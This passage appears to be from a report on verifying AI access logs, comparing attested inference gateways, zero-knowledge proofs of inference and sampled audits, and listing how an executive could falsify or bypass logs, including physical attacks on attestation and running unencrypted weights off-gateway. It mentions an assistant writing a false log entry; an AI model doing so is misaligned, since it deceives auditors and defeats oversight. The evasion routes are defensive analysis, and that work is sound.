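The first and last rows come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but they published the unflattering result for stock software and compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine.

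### When the suspect owns the building

Companies mostly use attestation when they rent machines and don't trust the software on them. In the running example, the suspect may own the machines and the building that houses them, and could give a technician months alone with the hardware. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that undermined attestation on several families of server processors. Anyone who obtained an attestation key could sign reports for a gateway that never ran, and every false entry attributed to that gateway would pass the checks above.

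The manufacturers say these products do not promise to stop such attacks. Laurie and colleagues similarly write that standard server protections from AMD and Intel mainly defend against privileged software on the host and may not stop physical attacks. Their draft would require anyone making claims about a system to declare whether physical threats are in scope.

Apple plans for physical attackers. It photographs the components of its own servers at high resolution before sealing them, fits a tamper switch, and has several teams check the machines again on arrival while an outside observer watches. In Google's data centres, any component that could leak user data must pass attestation through two independent vendors, so a single leaked key shouldn't be enough to pass. Apple (2026) has also published an assurance report on its controls for putting these servers into service, covering the year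 to April 2026.

Apple's service hides which user sent a request, so an attacker who had broken into one server couldn't steer a chosen victim's requests to it. This defence wouldn't stop the executive, who is both the attacker and the user and could run the session on the compromised machine. To prevent that, a developer would need outsiders to inventory the hardware and control access to it, or would have to keep the unrestricted model in a building that somebody else runs.

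Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation only shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing how people run AI models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A company executive is a weaker opponent than a state, and would need equipment and a skilled accomplice to defeat the gateway. That is harder than making the original false entry, which took only an assistant willing to write a line of text.

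### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference replaces trust in the chip with mathematics. It can convince an outsider that a particular model produced a particular output, without showing the outsider the model. The prompt and reply can also stay secret if the proof refers to them only by their hashes. Re-running the model would require access to all of these. The method works roughly like this:

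1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. During or after the session, the developer's software records every intermediate number in the calculation and commits to those too.
3. It expresses the calculation as a very long list of equations. Each one says that some sum, product or table lookup came out right.
4. The commitments determine a random challenge, which the prover can't know before fixing its numbers. The challenge combines all the equations into a few that the verifier can check.
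5. The prover opens a small part of the committed data, masked with random numbers so that it reveals nothing about the weights.

The fourth step works because a wrong calculation is very unlikely to survive a random combination. Let *eᵢ* be the amount by which equation *i* fails, so an honest calculation has *eᵢ* = 0 throughout. The verifier picks a random number *r* and checks one sum:

```
e₁ + e₂·r + e₃·r² + ... + eₙ·rⁿ⁻¹ = 0
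```

If even one *eᵢ* isn't zero, this is a polynomial equation in *r* with at most *n* − 1 solutions. With 10^12 equations and 10^37 possible values of *r*, a cheating prover would pass the check less than once in 10^25 attempts. Real systems use more elaborate versions of this check, partly so that the verifier never has to read the whole list.

These proofs have become much faster. As a baseline, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another system, DeepProve, on small GPT-2 models using ordinary processors. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in a minute and a half. Solberg also describes FlashProve, which Anthropic developed around the same time.

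| System | Model | What it proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 s on 32 CPU threads |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s on 32 CPU threads |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | About 220 s on one GPU |
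| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | Sampled parts of one reply | 450 s of GPU time |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For example, Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which a developer could easily afford for the few sessions that use unrestricted models.

Sable isn't zero-knowledge, though. Each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each of its proofs checks a single token. It doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as a complete one. Sable checks every generated token and the rule for stopping. Neither has been demonstrated on anything like the executive's 50,000-token session.

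Exact proofs use whole numbers, but models normally run with rounded decimals, so Sable proves an integer version of the model. The integer and ordinary versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On a broad knowledge test, the integer version scored 81.8% and the ordinary version 83.2%. This loss is tolerable, but staff would have to use the integer version for the proof to match what they saw.

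Song avoids this by proving that sampled pieces of the original calculation are correct to within rounding error. The default settings allow a provider to replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer worried about being sold a cheaper model, but it could let a provider remove the officials' names from an access log. Lowering the limit to a tenth would take more than six times as many samples. A full proof for the small Qwen model already takes about 103 times as long as generating the reply.

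In all these systems, the proof shows that somebody has a valid record of the calculation but, as Song states, not which machine performed it. The proof also doesn't establish when the calculation ran or for which user, so a genuine red-team session logged in place of the executive's would pass, as it would in a re-run.

### Auditing selected requests

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) avoids most of the proving work by generating proofs for only a few requests. It is aimed at companies that secretly serve a cheaper model than advertised or charge for tokens they never generated.

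The company first commits to its full-precision model. For every request, it also commits to the scores from which the model chose each token. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and, after receiving the answers, reveals their identity and demands proofs. Each proof shows how far the committed scores are from those of the full-precision model. As with Token-DiFR, many large distances suggest that the company used a cheaper model.

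If the company cheats on a share *α* of requests, and an audit recognises a cheated request with probability *d*, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching it is:

```
audits = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α × d)
```

With *α* at 10% and *d* at 1%, this comes to about 3,000, however many requests the company serves. In the tests, the method detected 1.3% to 10.3% of requests that ran with coarser numbers and at least 42% of those that went to a smaller model. Recording the commitments slowed the service by 1% or less. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. Guo and colleagues present the method as an alternative to trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside an Intel TDX enclave. A version without such hardware would need cryptographic proofs, which take much more computation.

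Like a random audit of transcripts, this method works best when cheating is common. If one request in 10,000 were false, the same 1% recognition rate would require about 3 million audits. The method also depends on the company cheating to save money and being unable to tell the auditor from a customer. But the executive saves no money by lying and has no reason to interfere with an auditor's own requests.

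A developer could adapt the idea by letting the auditor choose entries from the access log and demand proofs for them. But the proof would test only the model and the output, and the executive's entry gave both correctly, so the entry would pass.

### Which fields each method binds

A method binds a field if nobody can enter a false value there without breaking the method's assumptions. For the gateway, one assumption is that nobody has opened the hardware.

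| Field | Attested gateway | Zero-knowledge proof of the full session | IMMACULATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Binds the credential, but not the person who asked for the work | No | No |
| Declared purpose | No; fixes only the wording and when the user gave it | No | No |
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Statistically, over many audits |
| Time | Yes, to between two log receipts | No | No |
| Summary | No | No | No |
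| Transcript hash | Yes | Shows that the model can produce the text, not that this session did | Statistically, for audited requests |
| Missing entries | Prevents them for sessions through the gateway | No | No |

The gateway could have a second model write the summary inside the protected system. Attestation would then show which model wrote it and from what text, but the summary could still be wrong.

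With the gateway in place, the executive's entry would contain the assistant's account, the correct model and hours, and the hash of the real conversation. The words "robustness evaluation" would still be there, but an auditor who opened the transcript would see that they were false and know whose account to ask about.

The executive's better option would be to bypass the gateway. Researchers need usable weights to train and fine-tune a model, so unencrypted copies exist before the gateway loads one. Running such a copy on other machines would not create an entry or advance the counter, and the log's proofs would still verify.
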